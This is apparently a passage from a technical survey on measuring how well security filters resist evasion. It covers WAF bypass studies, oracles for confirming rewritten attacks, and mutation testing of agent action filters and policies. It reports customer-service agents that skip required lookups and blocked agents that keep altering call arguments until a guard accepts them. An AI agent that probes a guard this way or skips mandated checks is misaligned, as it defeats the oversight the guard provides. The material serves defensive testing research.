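These studies report their results in units that have little in common, as the warehouse filter illustrates. It blocks the 8 calls that contain "Depot 7" and allows the other 16.

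| What the tester counts | Who counts something similar | Warehouse filter |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct forbidden calls that pass | Appelt and colleagues | 16 |
| Share of forbidden calls that pass | (the evasion rate) | 67% |
| Share of blocked calls that can be rewritten to pass | Qu and colleagues | 100% |
| Average number of tries before one passes | Qu and colleagues | 1.5 |
| Passing calls with no unnecessary change | Akhavani and colleagues | 2 |
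| Classes of change that work | Akhavani and colleagues | 1 |

The third row is 100% because a tester can get any of the 8 blocked calls through by changing the depot's name. The fourth assumes that each try is equally likely to pick any of the 24 calls, so two in three succeed. The fifth starts from the blocked call that ships paint to "Depot 7" with the item first. Changing the item or the order doesn't help a call get through, so only the two calls that change just the name count, and both belong to one class. Demetrio and colleagues' main measure, the fall in a classifier's confidence, doesn't apply because this filter has no confidence score.

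All six numbers are correct, but a tester can't convert one into another without knowing how the test worked. A count of distinct bypasses grows with the size of the grammar and the time available. If the warehouse began to stock a fifth item, the count in the first row would rise from 16 to 20, but the evasion rate would stay at 67% because the filter was no worse. Appelt and colleagues count distinct attacks because more examples help whoever repairs the rules. The count is sensible for that purpose but would be a poor way to compare two firewalls.

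Akhavani and colleagues' 1,207 bypasses are about 0.3% of the requests they sent, but this is not an evasion rate because they removed redundant bypasses from the 1,207 and left them in the total number of requests. They also counted each combination of firewall and framework separately, so one mistake in a firewall could be counted several times if several frameworks recovered the attack.

The average number of queries can also mislead because it leaves some attacks out. On one collection of attacks against ModSecurity, Qu and colleagues' tool needed 9.8 queries on average and a version of WAF-A-MoLE needed 30.1, but these averages include only the attacks that both tools rewrote successfully. They exclude attacks that only one tool could get through, which were probably harder, and all the queries that either tool made on attacks it failed to rewrite. Someone planning a test would need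 to know those query counts as well.

Results can differ widely even when two studies use the same unit and the same firewall. Qu and colleagues found that ModSecurity missed only 0.1% of the plain attacks in one collection, in most request formats. In *Adversarial ModSecurity* (Montaruli, Demetrio and colleagues, 2023), ModSecurity's best configuration missed 30%. ModSecurity adds up the weights of the rules that match a request and blocks the request if the total exceeds a threshold. Montaruli and colleagues set the threshold so that the firewall blocked only 1% of harmless samples. Those samples were complete SQL queries, which look much more like attacks than a typical visitor's input does, so the threshold probably had to be high, and many attacks fell below it.

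*ModSec-AdvLearn* (Floris, Scano and colleagues, 2023), a later version of the same work, supports this explanation. It used a newer set of rules and added a second data set, whose harmless samples came from real web traffic. With the default rules and a 1% false positive rate, ModSecurity detected 64% of attacks in the original data and 93% in the new data. The attacks differed too, so the harmless samples may not account for the whole gap. McHugh's objection to the DARPA evaluations also applies here, because a detection rate at a fixed false positive rate depends on the harmless traffic as much as on the attacks.

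### Training a firewall on generated attacks

Montaruli and colleagues used generated attacks to improve the ModSecurity firewall. Experts set the weights of ModSecurity's rules by hand, according to how serious each kind of attack is. The researchers kept the rules but trained a classifier to combine them. The classifier uses the list of matching rules to predict whether a request is an attack.

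They trained it on 10,000 harmless queries and 10,000 attacks. For a second version, AdvModSec, they used WAF-A-MoLE to rewrite 5,000 of the training attacks to evade the first version, then trained again with these included. To test the models, they used WAF-A-MoLE to rewrite 2,000 other attacks separately against each one, querying the model up to 2,000 times per attack. The best results came from a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. All figures below are at a 1% false positive rate.

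| Model | Plain attacks detected | Rewritten attacks detected |
|---|---|---|
| ModSecurity, best configuration | 69.6% | 55.6% |
| Random forest, plain attacks only | 87.6% | 63.0% |
| Random forest, with rewritten attacks (AdvModSec) | 84.5% | 79.0% |

Learning the weights helped most with plain attacks. Adding rewritten attacks to the training data helped most with rewritten attacks, but lowered detection of plain ones by about three percentage points. Montaruli and colleagues describe AdvModSec as 42% more robust than ModSecurity, which is a relative gain. The share of rewritten attacks detected rose by 23 percentage points, from 55.6% to 79.0%, so the share missed fell from 44% to 21%.

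But the researchers used the same tool, WAF-A-MoLE, to rewrite attacks for both training and testing. The test attacks were new and optimised against the final model, which makes this a much better test than reusing the training examples. However, the kinds of change were the same, so the experiment doesn't show how AdvModSec would handle a kind that was absent from its training. Montaruli and colleagues argue that other tools would have made AdvModSec look more robust than it is, because they optimise less well and many use only some of WAF-A-MoLE's changes. This is a good reason not to test with a weaker tool, but it doesn't apply to a tool with additional kinds of change, such as the one Qu and colleagues later built.

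Montaruli and colleagues' own analysis gives some reason to doubt that AdvModSec would resist other tools equally well. They examined a simpler version of it and found that the additional training had moved weight away from rules that WAF-A-MoLE could avoid triggering. Some of that weight went to rules that matched whether or not the tool had rewritten the attack, which should help against other tools too. The rest went to rules that matched only because of the rewriting. A classifier that relies on these rules has partly learned to recognise WAF-A-MoLE's output, and an attack rewritten in another way might not trigger them.

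Qu and colleagues tried a similar defence, adding 1,341 rewritten attacks to the training data of one of their neural networks. Their tool's success rate against it fell from 26% to 18%, but the network's accuracy on ordinary data fell from 99.9% to 96.1%, or about 39 times as many errors. The training attacks came from the random version of their tool and the test attacks from the tree search version, but both use the same grammar, so this didn't test the defence on new kinds of change either.

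Floris and colleagues came closer to one, with a model whose training included no rewritten attacks. They assumed that an attacker can switch at most λ rules on or off by rewriting. For a model that adds up weights, the most this can change the score is λ times the largest weight, so they chose the weights to minimise

(training error) + λ × (largest weight).

This spreads the decision over many rules, so avoiding a few has little effect. With all the rules enabled, the model detected 98% of rewritten attacks in the dataset with real traffic, almost as many as plain ones. In the dataset with generated queries, it detected only 59% of rewritten attacks, against 83% of plain ones. Adding WAF-A-MoLE's attacks to the training data raised detection of rewritten attacks to 82% in the dataset with generated queries and left it almost unchanged in the one with real traffic.

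## How do testers know that a rewritten action still has its effect?

A rewritten call evades a filter only if the filter allows it and it still has the forbidden effect when it runs. Rewriting often breaks a call, and the filter may allow a broken call because it no longer resembles an attack. To tell broken calls from real evasions, a tester needs an oracle, which checks whether the effect occurred. Vigna and colleagues ran such a check on their victim machines in 2004. Writing an oracle can be harder than generating the test calls, which software testers call the *oracle problem*.

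### Broken calls on both sides of the filter

Suppose a generator writes 200 calls that are all meant to ship goods to Depot 7. The filter allows 40 and blocks 160, which suggests an evasion rate of 20%. The tester then runs the 40 allowed calls in a copy of the warehouse, and only 10 of them deliver anything to Depot 7. Reporting 10/200, or 5%, would also be wrong, because some of the 160 blocked calls may be broken too, and the evasion rate counts only valid calls. If w of the blocked calls would have worked, the rate is

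10 / (10 + w).

| Blocked calls that would have worked (w) | Evasion rate |
|---|---|
| 160 | 5.9% |
| 120 | 7.7% |
| 40 | 20% |
| 10 | 50% |
| 0 | 100% |

The rate returns to 20% when w is 40, because a quarter of the calls then work in both the passed and the blocked groups. Ignoring validity therefore doesn't distort the rate if the filter is equally likely to block working and broken calls. But a good filter should block working attacks more often than broken ones, which makes the true rate lower than 20%. If a filter mainly blocks malformed calls, the true rate is higher than 20%. The tester can estimate w by running a random sample of the 160 blocked calls.

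A tester can check whether a blocked call would have worked by running it again without the filter. *My Credentials, Please* (2026), which tests programs that give AI agents access to files, replays each malicious request with and without a sandbox, a barrier around the program. Without the sandbox, the request must return the contents of a planted credentials file. With it, the same request must fail, and a harmless request must still succeed. If the researchers skipped the run without the sandbox, they could credit the sandbox with stopping a request that would have failed anyway.

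Calls that would have failed anyway can be common. On a customer-service benchmark, Sankar and colleagues counted 551 invalid calls among the policy violations, almost as many as the largest category, authorisation failures, at 572. Nearly all the invalid calls came from telecom agents trying to use tools on the customer's own device. A filter should block such calls, but blocking them is not evidence that it resists evasion.

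Some firewall studies treat every input that passes as malicious. Li, Yang and Visser (2022) do so explicitly in *DaNuoYi*, reasoning that a passing input either attacks the website or gives the attacker information that helps a later attack succeed. But an ordinary greeting that passes also gives the attacker information, so passing doesn't show that an input is malicious. Their tool, which translates attacks from one programming language to another, found up to 3.8 times as many passing inputs as versions that handled one language at a time. This is a fair measure of progress only if translated inputs work about as often as the others, and translation could plausibly break more of them.

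### Four kinds of oracle

Testers can assume that a rewriting rule preserves the effect, run the call and inspect the result, compare how two parsers read it, or ask a person or a language model. Each method can go wrong in the warehouse:

| Oracle | Accepts a broken call if | Rejects a working call if |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed equivalence | the warehouse has given the name "HD7" to another building | (never, because it rejects nothing) |
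| Execution and a state check | paint from an earlier test is still at Depot 7 | an earlier test shipped the last of the paint |
| Comparison of parsers | the call is well-formed but the item is out of stock | it compares "HD7" and "Depot 7" as text |
| Judgement | the call looks plausible but the tool would refuse it | the judge doesn't know that "HD7" is Depot 7 |

Demetrio and colleagues gave a reason why each of the seven kinds of change made by their tool, WAF-A-MoLE, should preserve an attack's meaning. For example, the tool can change the capitalisation of SQL keywords because SQL ignores it. Qu and colleagues tested whether rewritten attacks still worked. They wrote 100 attacks by hand and set up six vulnerable web services, using two versions of a database and three scripting environments. They then ran about 10,000 rewritten attacks from WAF-A-MoLE and about 10,000 from their own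 tool, and compared the results with those of the original attacks. All the attacks from their own tool still worked, but half of WAF-A-MoLE's no longer worked after four rounds of changes.

The reasons Demetrio and colleagues gave are mostly sound, but the program searched for operators as strings of text and sometimes replaced letters in the middle of a longer word. A tester who reviewed only the written rules would have missed this fault.

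Qu and colleagues' perfect score doesn't cover the two public collections of attacks they used against commercial firewalls. They couldn't quickly build matching databases for those attacks, so they assumed the rewritten versions still worked. Floris and colleagues also assumed that WAF-A-MoLE's changes preserved function, both when they attacked their models and when they trained them. If many of the rewritten attacks were broken, the reported detection rates could be too high or too low, depending on whether the filter blocked the broken ones or let them through.

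In *Adversarial SQL Injection Generation with LLM-Based Architectures*, Karakoc and Yilmaz (2026) tested seven attack generators against ten firewalls, and also ran the attacks on a vulnerable website with a real database to see whether they executed. Of the attacks from their main generator, RADAGAS, 60% to 64% executed, compared with 21% to 37% for older methods. The comparison somewhat favours RADAGAS because it discards attacks that cause database errors during generation.

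Testers who know only how many attacks pass the filter and how many execute can't tell exactly how many do both, but they can set limits. If a share p passes and a share v executes, the share that does both is at least p + v − 1 and at most the smaller of p and v. Dividing these limits by v gives the lowest and highest possible evasion rates among attacks that execute. One version of RADAGAS got 92% of its attacks past a learned classifier, so its evasion rate must be at least 87%. Another got 49.5% past Cloudflare's firewall and had 64% execute, so its evasion rate could be anywhere from 21% to 77%. The limits are therefore widest when a filter is neither very strong nor very weak.

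An action can run without an error and still do no harm, and Karakoc and Yilmaz use "no effect" as one category of result. A stronger oracle looks for a particular effect. For example, *Taint-Style Vulnerability Detection and Confirmation for Node.js Packages Using LLM Agent Reasoning* (2026) requires an attack to call a marker function or print a prepared file, and for operating-system commands it deletes any traces left by earlier attempts. The strength of the oracle can vary within one study. *ChainFuzzer* (2026), which tests agents that combine several tools, counts an operating-system command as an attack once it reaches the function that runs commands, so it would accept a command that then fails. For injected program code, it must also observe a planted effect.

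*Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* (2026) inspects the database directly, because comparing a website's responses can reveal an unauthorised read but can't reliably reveal an unauthorised change. It also found that tests that delete or alter data can change the verdicts of later tests, so each test first creates the data it needs.

A state check detects only what its author specified. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) compares the behaviour of agents' test environments with written descriptions of their tools. In one small environment, the researchers planted 229 faults that changed a tool's behaviour, and their checker missed 225. It also raised false alarms on two of five harmless inputs designed to look like faults. One set a reservation's baggage count to the number it already had, and the other wrote a date with and without seconds. An evasion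 oracle that only compares states before and after a call could make both mistakes.

A tester can parse the rewritten action with the receiving program's parser and compare the result with the filter's parse. Akhavani and colleagues used only the receiving side of this comparison, requiring a web framework to recover the attack text. Comparing parsers is quick and changes no data, but it doesn't test whether the action has its effect.

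In *Cross-Site Scripting Adversarial Attacks Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Pasini, Maragliano and colleagues (2025) replicated a 2022 study by Chen and colleagues, in which a program learned to rewrite malicious scripts until neural networks no longer detected them. At least 98% of the rewritten scripts escaped detection. To see whether the escaped scripts still worked, Pasini and colleagues inserted each one into a template web page and checked whether the page's structure changed. Only 6% to 7% had lost their effect. The researchers then applied the same check to the text that each detector had prepared for its network, and 93% to 98% of these texts were no longer attacks.

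The detectors replaced uncommon words with a placeholder. This changed nearly half of the words in the rewritten scripts but only about 6% in ordinary ones. The attack still worked on the page, but the detector had erased most of it before classifying it. Pasini and colleagues regard this as a threat to the original study's validity, since a defender could refuse inputs with too many unknown words. Under the definition used here, the scripts are still evasions, because the page receives the original text. When the researchers penalised the program for scripts that did not survive the detector's preparation, 97% to 98% still evaded detection, so the detectors had other weaknesses.

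Their oracle counts any change to the page's structure as an attack, so it would probably flag harmless bold text. It also parses the page without running it in a browser, so it can't confirm that a script would execute.

**Judgement.** People and language models can assess effects that no database records, such as whether a message misled a customer. Their mistakes matter most when evasions are rare. Suppose 1,000 calls pass a filter and 10 of them work. A judge that recognises all 10 but accepts 5% of the broken calls will report about 60 evasions, six times the true number. The tester can correct for this by running a random sample of the calls and measuring how often the judge is wrong.

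The judge must also measure whether an attack still works, rather than how suspicious it looks. A second generator by Karakoc and Yilmaz keeps an attack only if another language model doesn't rate it too suspicious. Only 28% of its attacks executed. Without running an attack, it is hard to tell whether it is harmless or only looks harmless, so this selection step favors both kinds.

### The limit on deciding equivalence

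If calls can contain arbitrary programs, testers cannot build the most convenient oracle, one that decides whether any original call and its rewrite always have the same effect. This follows from a theorem Henry Rice published in 1953, which states that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether what the program computes has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

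Suppose the warehouse's tool accepted whole scripts, and someone had a procedure for deciding whether two scripts have the same effect. For any program P, they could write a script that runs P in isolation, discards its output and then ships paint to Depot 7. If P eventually stops, this script has the same effect as one that only ships the paint, but if P runs forever, no paint arrives. The procedure could therefore decide whether any given program stops, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this.

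Testers can often work around this theorem. Many particular pairs of programs are easy to prove equivalent, and a procedure that sometimes returns "don't know" can still be useful. Testers can also run a single call from a fixed starting state with a time limit, which is all the definition of evasion requires. The theorem is a bigger problem for assumed equivalence, where a rewriting rule has to hold for every call and every state.

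Restricted action languages can avoid the problem. The warehouse's original tool accepts only 24 forbidden calls, all of which finish, so a tester can list their effects. But some languages without loops still have the problem. Queries in relational algebra, the mathematical core of SQL, always finish, but no algorithm can decide for every pair of queries whether they give the same answer on every database.

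### Canonical effects

An agent may be able to make the same change by pressing a button, typing a command or calling a programming interface, even though these requests share almost no text. In *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) translate each request into a *canonical effect*, a record with ten fields, including the actor, the operation, the resource, the recipient, the quantity and the system that finally makes the change. Every field needs a value, so the translation must state any default that the request omits. In the warehouse, a call that ships paint to "HD7" and one that ships it to "Harbour Depot" would produce the same record, with Depot 7's database number as the recipient.

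Two actions can have equal records but different effects, because one might also change something that the record doesn't mention. Zhu and Wang treat two actions as matched in a given state only if their records are equal and both would cause the same security-relevant change from that state. The system that makes the change returns a receipt describing the state before and after. If the receipt is missing, the result is "indeterminate" rather than "denied", since the change may have happened. A tester should probably also label a call "indeterminate" if nobody can observe its outcome, and report it separately from evasions and broken calls.

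This approach depends on a restricted language. Zhu and Wang recommend that command-line access either offer a limited set of typed operations or stay outside the system, and they don't claim to decide whether arbitrary programs are equivalent. Their prototype covers 12 kinds of effect through five interfaces, and all 3,464 test runs had the expected outcome. But the requests were synthetic and had all ten fields already filled in, so the tests didn't cover the difficult step of working out an effect from free text.

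Harm can also come from a combination of actions. In 100 of Zhu and Wang's 1,732 scenarios, an agent reads a confidential document and then tries to send its contents to an outsider. A version of the check that compared each canonical effect with the policy but kept no history got all 100 wrong. An oracle that examines calls one at a time would fail in the same way.

A translation error can also affect both the filter and the oracle if they use the same translation. If "HD7" is given the wrong database number, the filter allows the shipment and the oracle wrongly reports that nothing went to Depot 7, so the tester still needs to check the depot itself.

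### Good outcomes with a skipped check

Some violations can't be detected from the final state. Suppose the warehouse's policy requires the agent to look up whether a floor is condemned before shipping anything there. An agent that skips the lookup but happens to choose a sound floor still leaves the warehouse in the correct state. A task that ends well although the agent skipped a required check is called a *near miss*.

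Whether it is also an evasion depends on what counts as an effect. If the state includes only the goods and their locations, nothing forbidden has happened. If the state also includes a log of earlier calls, shipping without a lookup can count as a forbidden effect that an oracle can test for. Sankar and colleagues' formal rules can express such requirements. For example, they reject a flight cancellation if the agent hasn't looked up the flight's details.

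Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *POLICYGUIDE*, measured near misses by customer-service agents. PolicyGuide tracks an agent's progress through a written procedure and tells it what to do next, while their earlier system, PolicyGuard, steps in only when the agent tries to change a record. The researchers took the tasks that ended correctly and counted the successful record-changing calls that lacked at least one required lookup:

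| | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 25.4% | 47.6% | 0% |
| PolicyGuard | 32.5% | 47.3% | 0% |
| PolicyGuide | 15.6% | 34.7% | 0% |

Kang and colleagues point out that the zeros for telecom result from the oracle's limits. It checks for lookups, but it can't check whether a customer agreed to a price or carried out steps on a phone in the right order. Order matters in 27 of the 50 telecom requirements, compared with three of the 71 in the other two policies.

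Two of the researchers therefore wrote separate checklists of the required telecom steps and reconciled them. Without a guard, the agent reached the right outcome in 79 of 160 runs, but followed the procedure in only 28 of those. With PolicyGuard, right outcomes rose to 88, but the number that also followed the procedure fell to 21. With PolicyGuide, the figures were 142 and 90, so more than a third of the successful runs still broke the procedure.

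Near-miss rates are hard to compare between systems because they exclude failed tasks, and each system fails on different ones. This may explain why two papers by the same researchers report different results. *PolicyGuard* (2026) reports fewer near misses with PolicyGuard than without a guard for every agent tested, but the later paper finds more with it on airline tasks.

The PolicyGuard paper also tested ToolGuard, which checks calls with fixed program code. ToolGuard raised the near-miss rate for all three agents, in one case from 14.7% to 35.5%. The researchers attribute this to blocked agents changing the arguments and retrying until the guard accepts the call, still without doing the lookup. If so, the agent is searching for a call that passes, much as a fuzzer does, and an oracle that checks only the final state would record the result as a success.

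## What does planting faults in the filter reveal about its tests?

Suppose a tester with a sound oracle sends a filter several hundred harmful calls, and the filter blocks them all. Either the filter is good or the calls were too easy. Mutation testing can check whether the calls were too easy by running them against mutants, which are copies of the filter with one planted fault each. If a mutant that lacks a rule still blocks every call, the tests would also have missed that rule's absence from the real filter.

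DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward (1978), in *Hints on Test Data Selection*, proposed this method for ordinary programs. Its result is the mutation score:

detected mutants / (all mutants − equivalent mutants).

An equivalent mutant behaves exactly like the original on every input, so no test can detect it.

Planted faults are small and artificial, and two assumptions connect them to real ones. The first, which DeMillo and colleagues called the *coupling effect*, is that tests that uncover simple errors often uncover much more complex errors too. The second, from *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation* by Budd, DeMillo and colleagues, is that a competent programmer who understands the task writes a program that is either correct or "close" to correct.

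Both assumptions are probably weaker for action filters. Someone writing a blocklist can understand the task and still not know every name for a building. An attacker also has a reason to look for the faults that simple tests miss, whereas users of an ordinary program run into its faults by accident.

Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, a framework for testing whether an agent has got worse after a change, derives a formula from the coupling effect. If a suite has mutation score τ and a real change alters the agent's behaviour by δ, the chance of detecting the change is at least

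τ(1 − e^(−δ/δ₀)),

where δ₀ depends on the average effect of one planted fault. For τ = 0.8 and δ = δ₀, this gives 51%. But the proof assumes that complex faults are coupled to simple ones that the mutation operators can produce, so the formula is no evidence that they are.

### Planting faults in a policy

Suppose the warehouse replaces its filter with one that has three rules, one for each name of Depot 7. The new filter blocks all 24 forbidden calls. Deleting one rule at a time gives three filter mutants. A suite that uses only "Depot 7" and "Harbour Depot" detects two of the mutants and scores 2/3, whether it contains one call with each name or all 16 calls with those names. Adding one call with "HD7" raises the score to 3/3.

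The old filter, with its one rule for "Depot 7", has only one deletion mutant. A one-call test suite detects that mutant and scores 1/1, although the filter allows 16 of the 24 forbidden calls. The mutants are made from existing rules, so a missing rule has no mutant. To test for missing rules, the tester needs another source of faults, such as the list of names in the warehouse's database.

In 2006, Martin and Xie applied the method to policies that determine who may do what to which resource, in *Automated Mutation Testing of Access Control Policies*. The following year, they listed likely faults in such policies in *A Fault Model and Mutation Testing of Access Control Policies*. Their policies use XACML, a standard language in which each rule permits or denies the requests that meet its conditions. One of their mutation operators reverses a rule's effect. Their sample policy has a rule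 that denies three named users access to a resource and another that permits everyone else, so this operator produces one mutant that lets the three users in and another that keeps everyone out. They also consider typing errors. A policy that names "demo5" instead of "demo:5" may still be valid XACML, but it no longer protects the intended resource.

Martin and Xie count a mutant as detected if it answers at least one request differently from the original policy. Nobody has to write down the right answers first, but a suite can therefore score well with wrong ones. Suppose the warehouse's old filter allows an "HD7" shipment, and the warehouse saves "allow" as the expected verdict. The test then detects a mutant that blocks everything, which raises the mutation score, even though the expected verdict lets an evasion through.

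### Mutants that change nothing

If the warehouse adds a fourth rule against sending paint to "Depot 7", deleting that rule produces an equivalent mutant, which behaves the same as the original filter because the general rule for "Depot 7" already covers paint. A tester who doesn't notice this will report 2/4 for the suite with two names, and no additional test can raise the score above 3/4.

The opposite mistake is worse. If the tester assumes that deleting the "HD7" rule changes nothing, perhaps because no clerk uses that name, they remove the one mutant that exposed the gap, and the same suite scores 2/2.

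Rice's theorem rules out a general test for equivalent mutants, just as it rules out a general test of whether two scripts have the same effect. Equivalence is easier to check in restricted policy languages. Martin and Xie used Margrave, which compares two policies and produces requests on which they differ. If there are none, the policies are equivalent. Margrave supports only some features of XACML, so it finds only some of the equivalent mutants.

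When the policy is written as prose for a language model, deleting a sentence may change nothing because the model infers the rule from the rest. *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)* (2026) describes a check for this. A coding agent writes faulty versions of another agent's prompt, and a probe tests whether each fault changes that agent's behaviour. In the experiments, 87% of the intended faults did, and the researchers excluded the rest. They suggest that the excluded faults were either unrealistic or ones the prompt resists. The probe may also have been too easy, in which case excluding those faults makes the test suite look better than it is.

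### Faults in multi-agent workflows

In *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows*, Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026) planted faults in ten systems where several agents share a task. Each system has a specification that lists its agents, the tools each agent may and must not use, and which agents can hand a conversation to which others. The surrounding software blocks prohibited calls, so the tool rules work as an action filter. In one customer-service system, for example, a triage agent hands customers to a question-answering agent or a seat-booking agent, and the question-answering agent must not change seats.

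Fourteen mutation operators each make one change to a specification:

- **Handovers:** remove, redirect, reverse or add one.
- **Tools:** take a tool from an agent, exchange it for another, make it return errors, or rename it.
- **Prohibitions:** delete one, turn one into a permission, or turn a permission into a prohibition.
- **Agents:** remove one, swap the instructions of two, or delete the instructions of one.

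Kahani and Bagherzadeh used three detection criteria. The structural criterion compares which tools, blocked calls and handovers occur in the original and the mutant. The outcome criterion compares the order of the steps and whether the agent completes the task or refuses. The safety criterion is met only if the mutant carries out a call that the original specification prohibits.

A language model writes each test as a request in ordinary language that exercises one element of the specification. The ten systems have 403 elements, including 248 prohibitions. One suite imitates a developer's quick tests and covers the agents within two handovers of the start, along with their permitted tools. Another tests a random tenth of the elements. A third imitates a benchmark of task success, with one test to reach each agent and one to use a tool. The reference suite tests all 403 elements.

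The operators produced 1,873 mutants, and a cap on the number per operator reduced these to 1,084. To save money, the researchers ran each mutant only on tests connected to the changed element. They ran each of these tests three times and counted the mutant as detected if at least two runs detected it. The experiment took 29,601 agent runs, or about nine tests per mutant.

| Suite | Structure | Outcome | Safety |
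|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's quick tests | 0.717 | 0.725 | 0.559 |
| Task success | 0.560 | 0.563 | 0.503 |
| Random tenth | 0.488 | 0.506 | 0.401 |
| Reference (all elements) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Even the best ordinary suite missed 44% of the safety faults. Ordinary tests have agents do permitted things, which still work when a fault removes a prohibition. Under the outcome criterion, the developer's suite detected 97% of the mutants that turned a permission into a prohibition, but only 62% of those that did the reverse. An action filter's tests probably have the same bias if they come from everyday use, because staff complain when the filter blocks harmless calls but may never notice a forbidden call that it would allow.

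The agent's behaviour also affects the safety score. A test can reveal a lifted prohibition only if the agent attempts the forbidden call. Kahani and Bagherzadeh point out that the ordinary suites would score zero with a model that never attempted such calls unprompted. A better-behaved agent can therefore make the same tests look worse. Someone testing only the filter can avoid this by sending it the forbidden call directly.

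The reference suite scores perfectly because of how the researchers chose the denominator. They counted a mutant only if at least one test connected to the changed element could detect it, and the reference suite contains all of those tests, so any mutant it missed was excluded. This left 983 of the 1,084 mutants for the structural criterion. If none of the other 101 were equivalent to the original, the reference suite would score 0.907 and the developer's suite 0.650. The true scores lie between these figures and the published ones. Kahani and Bagherzadeh present the reference suite only as an upper bound, and its lead partly reflects its size, since it has about ten times as many tests as the random suite.

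Some of the mutants excluded from the safety score were clearly not equivalent. The operator that turns a prohibition into a permission produced 126 mutants, all of which lifted the block on a forbidden call. Only 116 count towards the score, because no test reliably got the agent to make the forbidden call in the other ten.

Deleted prohibitions had the lowest scores, between 0.19 and 0.28 for the ordinary suites under the outcome criterion. Kahani and Bagherzadeh explain that an agent seldom attempts a forbidden action even after it becomes possible. That explanation fits the mutants that turn a prohibition into a permission, but not the ones that only delete it. By their definition, a tool stays unavailable until someone adds a permission, so deleting the prohibition can't lead to a forbidden call, and these mutants don't count towards the safety score. Their low scores presumably reflect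 a subtler change, such as the disappearance of a blocked attempt from the record. The safety score of 0.559 is more relevant to filters.

### Detections by chance

A language model can respond differently to the same request, so a test may appear to detect a fault when the agent has merely varied. Suppose an unmodified agent departs from its usual behaviour in a share q of runs. The chance that at least two of three runs depart is

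3q² − 2q³,

or 2.8% when q is 10%. That is low for one test, but a suite detects a mutant if any of its tests does. With nine independent tests, the chance of at least one false detection is 1 − 0.972⁹, or about 23%.

This kind of noise favours large suites, which have more opportunities for a false detection. In Kahani and Bagherzadeh's study, it could also add equivalent mutants to the denominator. They write that they report the remaining rate of chance detections, but they give no figure. They note that a smaller pilot ranked the reference suite first and the random suite last, as in the full study. A simple control would be to hide some unmodified copies of the filter among the mutants and count how many the suite "detects".

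Bhardwaj uses statistical tests instead of a majority vote. A mutant counts as detected if, on any scenario, the overall verdict changes, the pass rate changes by at least a set amount and the difference is statistically significant, or the distribution of outputs shifts significantly. These rules need a correction for the number of scenarios. If a tester checks 20 independent scenarios for a shift at the 5% significance level, an agent without a fault has a 64% chance of showing at least one significant shift.

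Random variation also makes equivalent mutants harder to identify. Bhardwaj defines a mutant as equivalent if its outputs have the same distribution as the original's for every input. Since no general procedure can establish this, he presumes equivalence if a set number of trials shows no significant difference. With few trials, this rule can exclude real faults from the score. For example, a mutant that allows a forbidden call 5% of the time has a 36% chance of blocking it every time in 20 trials.

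Some faults also affect too few tests to change an overall pass rate much. *Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions* (2026) tested seven faulty versions of an airline agent, including one without the rule about cancelling within 24 hours. For each fault, it recorded which scenarios involved the changed element separately from whether the suite detected the fault. If only 3 of 50 scenarios involved the deleted rule, for example, the pass rate could fall by at most six points, which could easily be chance when each scenario runs once. *REGATTA* (2026), which injects faults into business agents through their prompts, acknowledges that its method can't separate their effects from ordinary failures.

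A filter made of fixed rules has none of this noise if the tester sends it fixed calls, but if the filter is itself a language model, the tester has to repeat each call.

### Perfect scores on a chosen list

Several studies from 2026 report detecting every fault they planted. Zhu and Wang planted 24 faults in the configuration of their system, which translates requests from different interfaces into canonical effects. For example, they removed five of the routes by which an agent can cause an effect and added five that bypassed the check. The system's validator rejected all 24 faults, as well as all 720 mutants in a second set, which covered 60 routes with 12 faults each.

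The 720 mutants cover only three kinds of error. In 600 of them, one of the ten required fields is missing, and a single check that all ten are present would catch every one. Of the rest, 60 have a wrong identifier and 60 have a wrong type of action. The mutants also appear to be malformed requests rather than faulty copies of a filter, so they test whether the validator makes certain checks. They don't measure how well a set of test calls would find an error in a policy.

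Zhu and Wang limit their claim to the kinds of fault they listed. Their guarantee doesn't cover a route missing from both the inventory and the deployer's review. If the warehouse also accepted orders by telephone and nobody had listed the telephone, every mutant could fail validation while a phone order still sent paint to Depot 7. Zhu and Wang have also kept the software and test records private, so nobody else can add new kinds of fault and rerun the tests.

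In a related paper, *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), Zhu and Wang report that a separately written checker rejected all 2,692 altered records of agent activity. They had recomputed the outer checksums in 1,631 of these, so the checker couldn't detect those changes from a broken outer checksum. This is good evidence that the checker examines the content of the records. Zhu and Wang claim only that the result shows agreement between two implementations and detection of tampering for one record format.

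Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Keep the Process, Change the Supplier*, tested software that authorises an agent's calls and chooses which outside supplier carries them out. They disabled one safety mechanism at a time and ran the same 43 fixed tests on each of the five resulting mutants:

| Disabled mechanism | Tests that failed |
|---|---|
| Removing data the supplier should not receive | 2 |
| Checking that a supplier is eligible | 15 |
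| Enforcing a refusal of authority | 4 |
| Stopping when a call's outcome is unknown | 3 |
| Remembering completed calls | 2 |

The suite detected all five mutants, but it would have missed the first or the last without the two tests that detected that mutant. A mutation score doesn't distinguish between a fault that two tests detect and one that 15 detect, so the number of tests that detect each mutant is useful.

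Disabling a whole mechanism is also a large fault. In the warehouse, any forbidden call would reveal an empty blocklist, but only a call with "HD7" would reveal that this one name was missing. Waghmare and Sufi write that their small set of mutants "cannot establish mutation adequacy". They used scripted requests and no language model, so their results concern the software's tests, not its performance with a real agent.

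They found a different fault by listing every case in a small range. One part of their software accepts a new supplier if it gives the expected result in every regression test (a test that checks for unwanted changes) and meets other conditions. They generated 160 records to cover all the combinations, and the software accepted four. One of the four contained no tests, so it met the regression test condition without being tested. None of the five mutants concerned this rule.

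### A blind spot in the verifier

*TEXT2NGAC* (Habib, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used mutants to evaluate an automatic verifier and found a serious gap in it. The paper's system uses language models to translate written access policies into a graph of permissions and prohibitions. The verifier then checks the graph against the original sentences for contradictions, missing parts and duplicates. The researchers planted faults in the graphs, and the verifier served as the test suite.

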